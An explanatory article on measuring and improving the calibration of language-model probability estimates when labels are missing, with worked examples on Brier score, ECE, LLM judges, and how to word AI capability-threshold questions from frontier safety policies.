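# Calibrating language-model probability estimates when no ground truth is available

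## What calibration means and what is lost without the right answers

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a calibrated weather service forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. Researchers hold large language models to the same standard because people now ask the models for probabilities as well as answers.

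Checking a model's probability estimates is simple when we know the *ground truth*, the actual answer to each question. For many questions we don't, such as whether an AI system can already give real help to someone building a biological weapon. AI companies have written safety policies around *capability thresholds* like this one, which are described levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires some action. A language model will readily give a probability, say 0.8, that a system has crossed such a threshold, but without the right answer it is hard to know how far to trust that estimate or whether anything can improve it.

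### Scoring probabilities against known answers

A set of estimates is calibrated if, among the cases assigned probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and gets 70 per cent of them right is perfectly calibrated, although its estimates don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

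Measuring calibration takes two inputs per question: the probability, and a *label*, the recorded true answer. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the two, with true coded as 1 and false as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An estimate of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false, with lower scores being better.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration more directly. The analyst cuts the range from 0 to 1 into bins, takes the average estimate and the share of true cases in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of questions in it. Take twenty questions on which a model used only two values:

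| Estimate | Questions | Turned out true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Each bin holds half of the questions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The Brier score is 0.19. A forecaster who knows only that 11 of the 20 claims are true, and answers 0.55 every time, has an ECE of exactly 0 and a Brier score of about 0.25. This forecaster does better on ECE despite telling us nothing about any particular question, but does worse on the Brier score, which rewards separating likely claims from unlikely ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) criticises ECE for the same reason, among several others. It also reports that the measured ECE falls as the number of data points grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, so a test with few labelled questions tends to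 make a model look worse than it is. Binning can also make a model look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions within one bin can cancel (Hanada and Futami, 2026, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*). If estimates of 0.62 come true half of the time and an equal number of estimates of 0.68 come true 80 per cent of the time, a bin that holds both shows no gap.

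Most formulas for correcting probabilities work on the *log-odds*, or logit, scale, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has 1.39, 0.2 has −1.39 and 0.99 has 4.60. The scale runs to infinity in both directions, so a formula can stretch or shrink an estimate without pushing the probability past 0 or 1. Halving the log-odds pulls 0.8 down to 0.67 and 0.99 down to 0.91, which is roughly the correction one would want for overconfident forecasts.

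Calibration is easy to measure when labels exist, but even then developers seldom publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine had reported results on dozens of benchmarks, but none had reported calibration.

### The three numbers a language model can supply

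A human forecaster usually gives only one probability to score for a yes-or-no question, but a language model can give at least three, and they may not agree.

A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *token probability* is the probability it gives "yes" at the point where the answer belongs. The *stated probability* is the number it writes when someone asks how likely the claim is. The *sample frequency* is the share of repeated runs in which it answers "yes". A model might have a token probability of 0.93, write "75%", and answer "yes" in 16 runs out of 20. If the answer is the first token and the runs draw from the model's unaltered probabilities, the sample frequency approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows. The two can differ when the model writes out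 its reasoning first, because each run may reach a different conclusion.

None of these is, by construction, the probability that the claim is true. Token probability describes what text is likely to follow, which depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each model's answers, stated probabilities and labels fixed and changed only the context in which they measured token probability. The same answers had a mean token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probability or stated probability had the lower ECE. So a claim that "the model's confidence is calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which number it refers to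 and how that number was obtained.

Sample frequency has the strongest theoretical support of the three. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and predicts that, after ordinary pretraining, their frequencies will be calibrated on questions like those in the training data. The theory gives no reason to expect the same of models further trained by reinforcement learning, as most chatbots are, and it predicts that step-by-step reasoning can also break the calibration. The measure can also fail on a single question, because a model that has absorbed a common falsehood will repeat it in 20 runs out of 20.

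### Four ways for the truth to be missing

People say "there is no ground truth" about very different situations, and a method that works in one can be useless in another.

In machine learning, labels are usually missing because nobody has collected them, even though they exist or could be produced. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) refer to this case in *Calibration without Ground Truth* when they note that human labels are hard to get in highly specialised domains. A hospital, for example, could have three specialists re-read every scan, but doesn't because of the cost. More money and time would fix the problem, though perhaps not entirely, since specialists also make mistakes.

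In forecasting, the right answer is missing only because the event hasn't happened yet. We can't score a probability about next year's election until after the election, but we can check the forecaster's past record in the meantime. *On Individual Risk* (2014) rests the case for personal probabilities on the fact that we can compare large numbers of them with what happened.

Other quantities never become observable. For example, no amount of time or money will reveal whether a system would have enabled an attack if its developer had released it without safeguards last March, because that release never happened.

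The last case is a dispute about words, in which two people may agree on everything a system did in testing and still disagree on whether it gave "significant" help. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study the use of one language model to rate another's output. They observe that many items may have no correct rating when the criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, gives this condition a name. The criteria have several valid readings, and a rater forced to pick one answer has to resolve the ambiguity somehow. Disagreement between raters is common. In MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, human judges agreed about 80 per cent of the time over more than 5,000 judgments, according to Corrada-Emmanuel (2025),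 in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*.

A capability-threshold question can fall into any of the four, depending on its wording. One example is the claim "system X gives significant help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon". If the claim concerns performance on a harmless stand-in task in a laboratory, a controlled trial could answer it, and the label is merely expensive. Adding "by the end of next year" makes it a forecast. If it concerns what real attackers would achieve with an unrestricted copy, the answer is unavailable because nobody is going to run that experiment. The word "significant" is open to dispute in every version, and in practice people have to settle its meaning before a trial or a forecast can answer the question.

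### Why estimates alone cannot show calibration

Suppose a model has given a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 claims, and we have only those estimates. If the model is calibrated, 80 of the claims are true, but the estimates are consistent with any number from 0 to 100. If k claims are true, the ECE is |0.8 − k/100|, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The Brier score is 0.64 − 0.6 × k/100, which falls from 0.64 when every claim is false to 0.16 when 80 are true and 0.04 when all are true. More questions don't help, because even a million estimates of 0.8 are consistent with any proportion of true claims.

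Corrada-Emmanuel has worked out the corresponding logic for plain verdicts. Before anyone sees the responses to a ten-item test where each answer is "a" or "b", there are 286 possible combinations of how many responses of each kind are correct and incorrect. Learning that the test-taker answered "a" four times and "b" six times cuts these to 35, which still include a perfect score and a score of zero. A second test-taker's responses exclude some of these possibilities only if the two disagree on at least one item, because exactly one of them must be wrong on that item.

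So disagreement and contradiction provide some information without labels, which slightly qualifies the argument about the 100 claims. Suppose the model also gives 0.8 to the negation of each claim. Exactly 100 of these 200 statements are true, whatever the facts are, so the observed frequency is 0.5 and the ECE is 0.3. We can therefore measure miscalibration here without looking up any answers. But if the model gives 0.2 to each negation, as it should, the contradiction disappears and k can again be anything from 0 to 100, so coherent estimates may still be miscalibrated.

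*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures this blind spot for two models judging the same claims. In its illustration, both models see 100 pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its reverse. Both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. Those 6 errors can be detected without labels because opposite statements can't both be true. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which can't be distinguished from correct agreement without labels. Across 15 open-weight models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models' written answers jointly accepted were false, and counting contradictions could certify at least 11 per cent. Training a model to be consistent shrinks the detectable share towards zero without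 necessarily making the model more accurate.

Even where the majority answer is right, its share of the votes is the wrong probability to assign to it. Suppose 1,000 independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. They will split about 70 to 30 on every question and the majority will almost always be right, so answers with a vote share of 0.7 will be correct nearly 100 per cent of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, that as the crowd grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the voters' average accuracy is close to perfect. Real language models also share errors, which makes the majority right less often than it would be with independent voters, but one can't tell from the votes alone how much less often.

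Every repair must therefore bring in some assumption about the truth. Kong and colleagues assume that a second *reference model* is calibrated, and correct the first model against it. Someone who tests a model on *proxy questions*, checkable ones that resemble the uncheckable one, assumes that the model's errors are similar on both. Using imperfect labels also requires an assumption about the people who supply them. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to each case in a group, of which an annotator marks 70 per cent as true. If the annotator never errs, the model's estimates are too low. If the annotator recognises every true case but also marks a quarter of the false ones as true, the model is calibrated, because 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Hanada and Futami show that labels for more cases from the same annotator generally do not resolve this ambiguity, and that majority voting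 may not either. They can resolve it with several annotators, but only by assuming that the annotators err independently given the true answer and that each one's error rates do not vary with the model's score. That may be defensible for a panel of doctors, but it is much less so for a panel of language models with overlapping training data.

### One verdict borrows its calibration from a set

A single estimate of 0.8 cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself, because the claim is either true or false and neither outcome makes 0.8 wrong. Calibration is a property of a set of estimates, and the same estimate can be judged as part of many different sets. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "system X has crossed the threshold". Of all the claims to which it gives 0.8, perhaps 83 per cent are true, while among those about AI capabilities the figure might be 55 per cent. Both figures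 would be correct, but they would justify very different degrees of trust in the estimate.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes", each giving a different probability (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of the chance that a woman called Alice will die within twelve months. We can count deaths among people of her age, or of her age and occupation, but a class defined by everything we know about Alice contains too few people to count. For an unprecedented AI system, the class becomes too small after very little narrowing.

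*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) poses a dilemma for people who want calibration within groups to guarantee that equal scores mean the same thing for each individual. To be sure of that, they would need to know the right reference class for each individual. But if they had a general way of finding it, they could read the probability off the class directly and wouldn't need the guarantee. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* holds that the reference class problem, in its metaphysical form, affects only theories on which each event has one true probability. That may well be right as philosophy, but whoever vouches for the 0.8 still has to name a set and say why the verdict belongs in it. *On Individual Risk* allows that people can often make and defend a reasonable pragmatic choice, which is probably the most one can ask for.

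### What weak judges can recover

There is one encouraging result about ranking models without an answer key, but it is easy to read too much into it. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, considers language-model judges that score the answers of several candidate models. It examines when these scores determine the candidates' true ranking, given unlimited data but no knowledge of the true scores or how good the judges are.

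With two score levels, good and bad, one judge is enough to rank the candidates if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every candidate. If the judge may favour its own answers, two judges and four candidates suffice. If a judge approves 90 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones, a candidate with a fraction π of good answers gets an approval rate of 0.3 + 0.6π, which rises with π. A candidate with 70 per cent good answers gets 0.72 and one with 50 per cent gets 0.60, so even this poor judge ranks them correctly.

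With three or more levels, the guarantee fails even for a judge that treats all candidates alike. Suppose candidate A receives scores of 1, 2 and 3 in proportions 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and candidate B in proportions 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20. If the judge is perfect, B is ahead with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. If the judge instead gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, the true averages are 2.30 for A and 2.25 for B, so A is ahead. The judge's scores are the same in both cases. In the geometric picture behind the earlier title, the possible score distributions fill a triangle (a simplex), each judge's scoring pattern defines a smaller triangle inside it, and different smaller triangles can enclose the same observed points.

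The theorem shows that with three score levels, the order of some candidates cannot be recovered, but a candidate with mostly 3s will still beat one with mostly 1s under any reasonable assumption about the judge. In experiments on five benchmarks, Vossler and colleagues relaxed the assumption that a judge errs equally for all candidates. On three benchmarks, the new ranking's correlation with the original stayed above 0.95. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with three score levels, it fell to 0.86. It fell furthest, to 0.77, on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test with right-or-wrong scoring, so two-level scoring does not protect a ranking when the assumption about the judge is in doubt.

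The two-level result is of limited use for calibrating probabilities, because calibration depends entirely on the candidates' levels and the result gives only their order. For example, approval rates of 0.72 and 0.60 fit the judge above if the true rates are 70 and 50 per cent. They fit equally well with a strict judge that approves no bad answers and three quarters of the good ones, if the true rates are 96 and 80 per cent. They also fit a lax judge that approves half of the bad answers and 80 per cent of the good ones, if the true rates are about 73 and 33 per cent. The theorem also does not cover the order of individual claims, because it ranks candidates, each of which has a distribution of scores.

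The negative result is limited in a similar way. It shows that a finer scale introduces more unknown facts about the judge, and that the scores alone may not determine them. It doesn't prove that a probability on a 100-point scale must be worse than a yes or no, because the theorem is about judges who sort answers into grades, not forecasters who put a number on a claim.

A mediocre judge that errs consistently could support the claim that system X passes more of the test tasks than system Y. If a capability threshold is set at 80 per cent of the tasks, evaluators also have to find out how often the judge marks a failed task as passed.

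## Turning a capability threshold into an answerable question

Most capability thresholds are a sentence or two describing what an AI system could help someone do, or could do by itself, and few specify a test score that counts as reaching them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and lists capability thresholds in nine of them. xAI's and Magic's policies rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but the others are worded more loosely, so people can disagree about what they mean. If a language model gives only a probability, readers can't tell which meaning it refers to.

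### Thresholds in policies and laws

In OpenAI's policy, as METR recorded it in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. The baseline is what they could do with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds "expected harm at severe scale". Microsoft has four levels for the same weapons, and high differs from medium partly in that the model provides "a meaningful uplift" rather than "some assistance".

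Laws mostly let companies word their own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act is more demanding. Signatories must define "measurable" tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The requirement that tiers be measurable is in tension with Microsoft's policy, in which the company defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility".

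The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, with effective dates between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A question about "Anthropic's threshold" therefore needs to include the policy's version number.

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer runs tests and then asks people to judge what the results mean. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices and scored it on a public set of biology questions, among other tests. The verdict can be mostly a decision about how to treat the model. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI wrote that it was "being treated as High capability on biology" but "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". A company can treat a model as High even if it doubts that the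 model is, as long as the probability exceeds the company's action cut-off, the level above which it acts as if the model had met the threshold.

"Has system X reached High?" could be a question about what the developer will announce, whether the system passes the developer's tests, or whether it can really give the help the threshold describes. A language model that has read the announcement can answer the first question correctly without being able to answer the third.

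### A pass mark that moves with the task mix

Putting a number in the threshold removes only some of the ambiguity. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's estimates also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs and serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

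Suppose a policy sets its threshold at "half of such tasks". The overall figure of 46 per cent just misses it, but the phrase does not fix how many tasks of each type there should be. The figures for the two types cover a different period and perhaps other task lengths, so they are not components of the 46 per cent, but they will do for an invented test. If a fraction w of the test is monitoring and the rest is serving code, the success rate is

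0.79w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.54w

The agents' score reaches one half when w, the share of monitoring tasks, is about 0.46. The same agents score 41 per cent on a test with 30 per cent monitoring tasks and 57 per cent on a test with 60 per cent, so the choice of tasks largely determines whether they meet the threshold.

A change in the mix of tasks can also create a trend. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in success rate from 23 to 46 per cent does not measure a change in capability alone. If agents always complete 70 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 22 to 60 per cent would produce the same rise with no improvement in the agents. The real agents very probably did improve, but we can't work out by how much from these two figures.

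Anthropic reports a similar-sounding figure that measures something else. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and only successes without help. The question "Does AI do half of the research?" could get a different answer under each definition.

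### Observed or expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research concerns a doubling, observed or expected, of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026 the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also took expected progress into account. A language model asked that week whether "Anthropic's AI has met the threshold" could therefore have given a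 well-founded estimate of either 0.2 or 0.95, depending on how it read the question.

Restricting the question to observed progress would still leave choices about which models to include and how to analyse the data. The main outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

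If we accept the interval as stated and assume that the errors around 1.9 are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true rate is above 2 and an over 95 per cent chance that it is above 1.5. A small change in the threshold's wording would therefore change the answer from "probably not" to "almost certainly".

The question also needs to specify whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI, because otherwise the model could answer about either. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If so, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That contribution alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one, which is further from a doubling than the total of 1.9.

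### Writing the question

The aim is a question to which two people who knew all the same facts would have to give the same answer. The research example could become:

| What to fix | Loose wording | Fixed wording |
|---|---|---|
| System | "OpenAI's agents" | One named model version in one named agent program |
| Tools and effort | "can complete" | The tools staff had in October 2026, at most $200 of computing per task, no human help |
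| Task set | "research tasks" | 200 tasks drawn at random from those staff delegated in October 2026, each needing two to four hours of human work |
| Success rate | "most" | At least 100 of the 200, as judged by the researcher who set each task |
| Date | "soon" | By 31 March 2027 |

People tend to forget the limit on effort. EconoTimes reported that in October OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Agents may be able to do quite different things at those two levels of spending.

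Even the fixed version of the question is about a test result, and test results are noisy. A system with a true success rate of 46 per cent would complete at least 100 of 200 randomly drawn tasks about one time in seven. Someone who wants to know whether the true rate exceeds one half can ask that directly or use more tasks.

Many thresholds combine several conditions and need to be split into separate questions. OpenAI's High level in biology requires that the model helps novices, that the help enables them to create the threat, and that tools from 2021 would not have done as much. If a language model gives each of these three conditions a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them hold can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and it is 0.51 if they are independent. A better method is to ask for the probability of the first condition, then of the second given the first, then of the third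 given both, and multiply the three answers. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it either enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat or completes the whole engineering cycle without people. If these two conditions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that at least one holds is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how much they overlap.

Next, separate "will it pass this test?" from "does passing mean that the threshold is met?" The two combine as follows:

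P(met) = P(pass) × P(met, if it passes) + P(fail) × P(met, if it fails)

A model might give a 0.9 chance that a system passes the test, a 0.6 chance that a system which passes has met the threshold, and a 0.1 chance that one which fails has met it anyway. The probability that the system has met the threshold is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. Someone who asked a single vague question could easily have got 0.9, because the model had answered the easier question of whether the system would pass. If the questions are separate, running the test also supplies a label for the 0.9. The 0.6 depends on disputed words like "meaningful" and may never get a label.

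The last step is to assemble the evidence, so that the estimate doesn't depend on what the model remembers. Each test result should come with the version, tools, tasks and date of the test. Surveys need even more context, because a bare "4x" in the prompt doesn't show what respondents were asked or how the survey was run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for the exact question in an Anthropic staff survey and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) thought that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

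### When the model chooses the target

One alternative to this work is to let a capable model decide what the question means. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested something close to this. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts a risk from past records, in settings where past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes.

One setting was a child-welfare hotline, whose staff want to know how likely a child is to be the subject of another report if they do not investigate. The records mix children whose cases led to an investigation, and perhaps to help, with children whose cases did not. Suppose staff investigated the cases of 80 out of 100 similar children. Another report followed for 8 of those 80, and for 10 of the 20 whose cases staff did not investigate. The overall rate is 18 per cent, but the rate without investigation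 is 50 per cent, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. A program trained on all the records predicts 18 per cent, and so rates as safe the children whom the investigations helped.

Zhang and Coston varied the guidance in the prompt over seven conditions and collected 9,240 responses. This is how often the code aimed at the right quantity:

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
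|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task and data | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None beyond the task and data | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the decision and its effects | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure all specified | Both groups | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

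The newer group included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the weakness isn't limited to old models. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because that dataset is famous among researchers who study cause and effect. If they are right, the models did well where they had seen the problem before, and they may do worse on unprecedented questions.

Without guidance, 57 per cent of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. Most of those responses openly warned the reader, but a reader who took only the number, which is usually all that goes into a spreadsheet, would have missed the warning.

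The experiment tested code for predictive models, not probabilities about AI systems, and it covered only one way of picking the wrong quantity. But the same mistake is possible with capability thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". A language model given a log showing few cases of misuse may instead estimate the risk with safeguards in place.

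Encouragingly, a few plain sentences about what the decision was and how it affected the outcomes were enough to bring almost all of the newer models to the right target. The equivalent for a capability threshold would be to state whether safeguards are on, who is using the system and what the answer is for.

Human review is a weaker protection than it sounds. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 per cent of choices such as what to measure. Agreement between models is not much reassurance either, since whole panels of them have misread a question about ransom payments.

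### Evidence the model never sees

A model may lack the facts to answer even a well-written question. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good example because METR described what was missing. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

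In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A language model with only the public sentence would have had good reason to give a low probability, and could not have known how close the call was.

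Unreleased models are another gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looks only at public models can make a case for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this case fails once internal models are included.

The prompt should probably include METR's published conclusions, but the model's estimate will then mostly repeat METR's judgment, and a second model given the same evidence will not provide an independent check on it. Full access to the redacted evidence would not have settled everything either, since METR says much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

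Recalibration can't fill such gaps. Suppose 20 companies look identical from public evidence, 8 of them have crossed a threshold, and a model gives each a probability of 0.4. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. Now suppose internal data would split the companies into two groups of ten, with 7 having crossed in the first group and 1 in the second. Estimates of 0.7 for the first group and 0.1 for the second would also be perfectly calibrated, with a better Brier score of 0.15. A recalibration formula whose only input is the model's estimate turns every 0.4 into the same new number, so it cannot separate the two groups.

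## Obtaining a number and setting the sampling temperature

Suppose we want the probability that a named research agent will complete at least 100 of 200 randomly drawn tasks. We can get it from a language model as a token probability, a stated probability or a sample frequency. *Sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, affects each of the three differently.

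### Access, cost and typical errors

| Measurement | Access | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the possible answer tokens | One short run | Too close to 0 or 1; depends on the preceding text |
| Stated probability | Text only | One run | A few favourite values, mostly high |
| Sample frequency | Text only, but temperature control helps | 10 to 40 runs | Depends on temperature; counts a repeated mistake as certainty |

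To get a token probability, one asks the model for a one-word answer and requests the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Many proprietary models don't allow this (Jawad and Caragea, 2026, *CaliDist*). Where a provider does, a typical method is to request the top 20 tokens and look up the one that stands for "True" (*When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, 2026). The same word can appear as several different tokens, for example in capitals or with a leading space, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants.

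Some of the probability may also go to text that isn't an answer. If "yes" has 0.20 and "no" has 0.04, the figure to report is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04) = 0.83. This correction matters most for *base models*, which have had only pretraining. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that with their best prompt, base models put on average 24 per cent of their probability on the valid answers. The figure was 99 per cent for *post-trained* models, which have had further training to follow instructions.

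Post-training also seems to damage token probabilities. In the same tests, which covered up to 20 open-weight models, many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one answer to almost every question. Results for models that reason at length before answering varied by developer. The gpt-oss and Magistral models also concentrated their probability on one answer, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs more widely.

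Extreme scores may still contain useful information, although Müller and colleagues are right that no later correction can recover information the scores have lost. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token probabilities after the original prompts were too high on average in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Yet when a right answer was randomly paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher token probability 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for stated probabilities. After a bare question, the figure for token probabilities fell to 57 per cent. At least for short factual answers, then, an overconfident token probability can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones if one reads it after a suitable prompt.

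Asking a model to state a probability takes only one run and no special access, but models tend to reuse a few numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Müller and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

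Training a model for the task helps, but not enough. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast events. Its stated probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 76 per cent of the time. But answers it gave a probability of about 0.93 were right only 70 per cent of the time, and those it gave about 0.75 were right only 44 per cent of the time.

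Most of these experiments ask a model to rate its own answer, whereas in a capability question the user supplies the claim. Kim and Kang also tested models on supplied answers. On average, the models rated a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 22 per cent of pairs they rated it lower. This suggests that models may be unreliable when asked how likely someone else's plausible claim is, although the models tested were small and the questions were trivia and school science.

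Sample frequency did best in the comparison by Müller and colleagues. They generated ten responses to each prompt and scored each response by the share of the other nine that agreed with it. Of the four methods they tested on long answers, only this one was well calibrated, and it remained so on difficult science questions. It also took ten times as much computation as generating a single response.

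But those questions all had clear right answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) had models choose the better of two chatbot responses, which is closer to the judgment a capability threshold requires. When the label was the response people preferred, Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.23 for sample frequencies. Qwen 32B did better with frequencies (0.08) than with stated probabilities (0.19). *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo et al., 2025), an earlier comparison of 12 models, also found that no method was always best, although stated probabilities did worst overall. Sample frequency is probably the best first choice for questions with definite answers, but it may not be calibrated for a new model and a new kind of question.

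### Temperature and one-token answers

Before choosing each token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by the temperature T, and the *softmax* function then turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible tokens, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of "yes". Dividing by T then has the effect of raising the odds to the power 1/T. For a "yes" probability of 0.90 at temperature 1:

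| Temperature | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 5.4 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |

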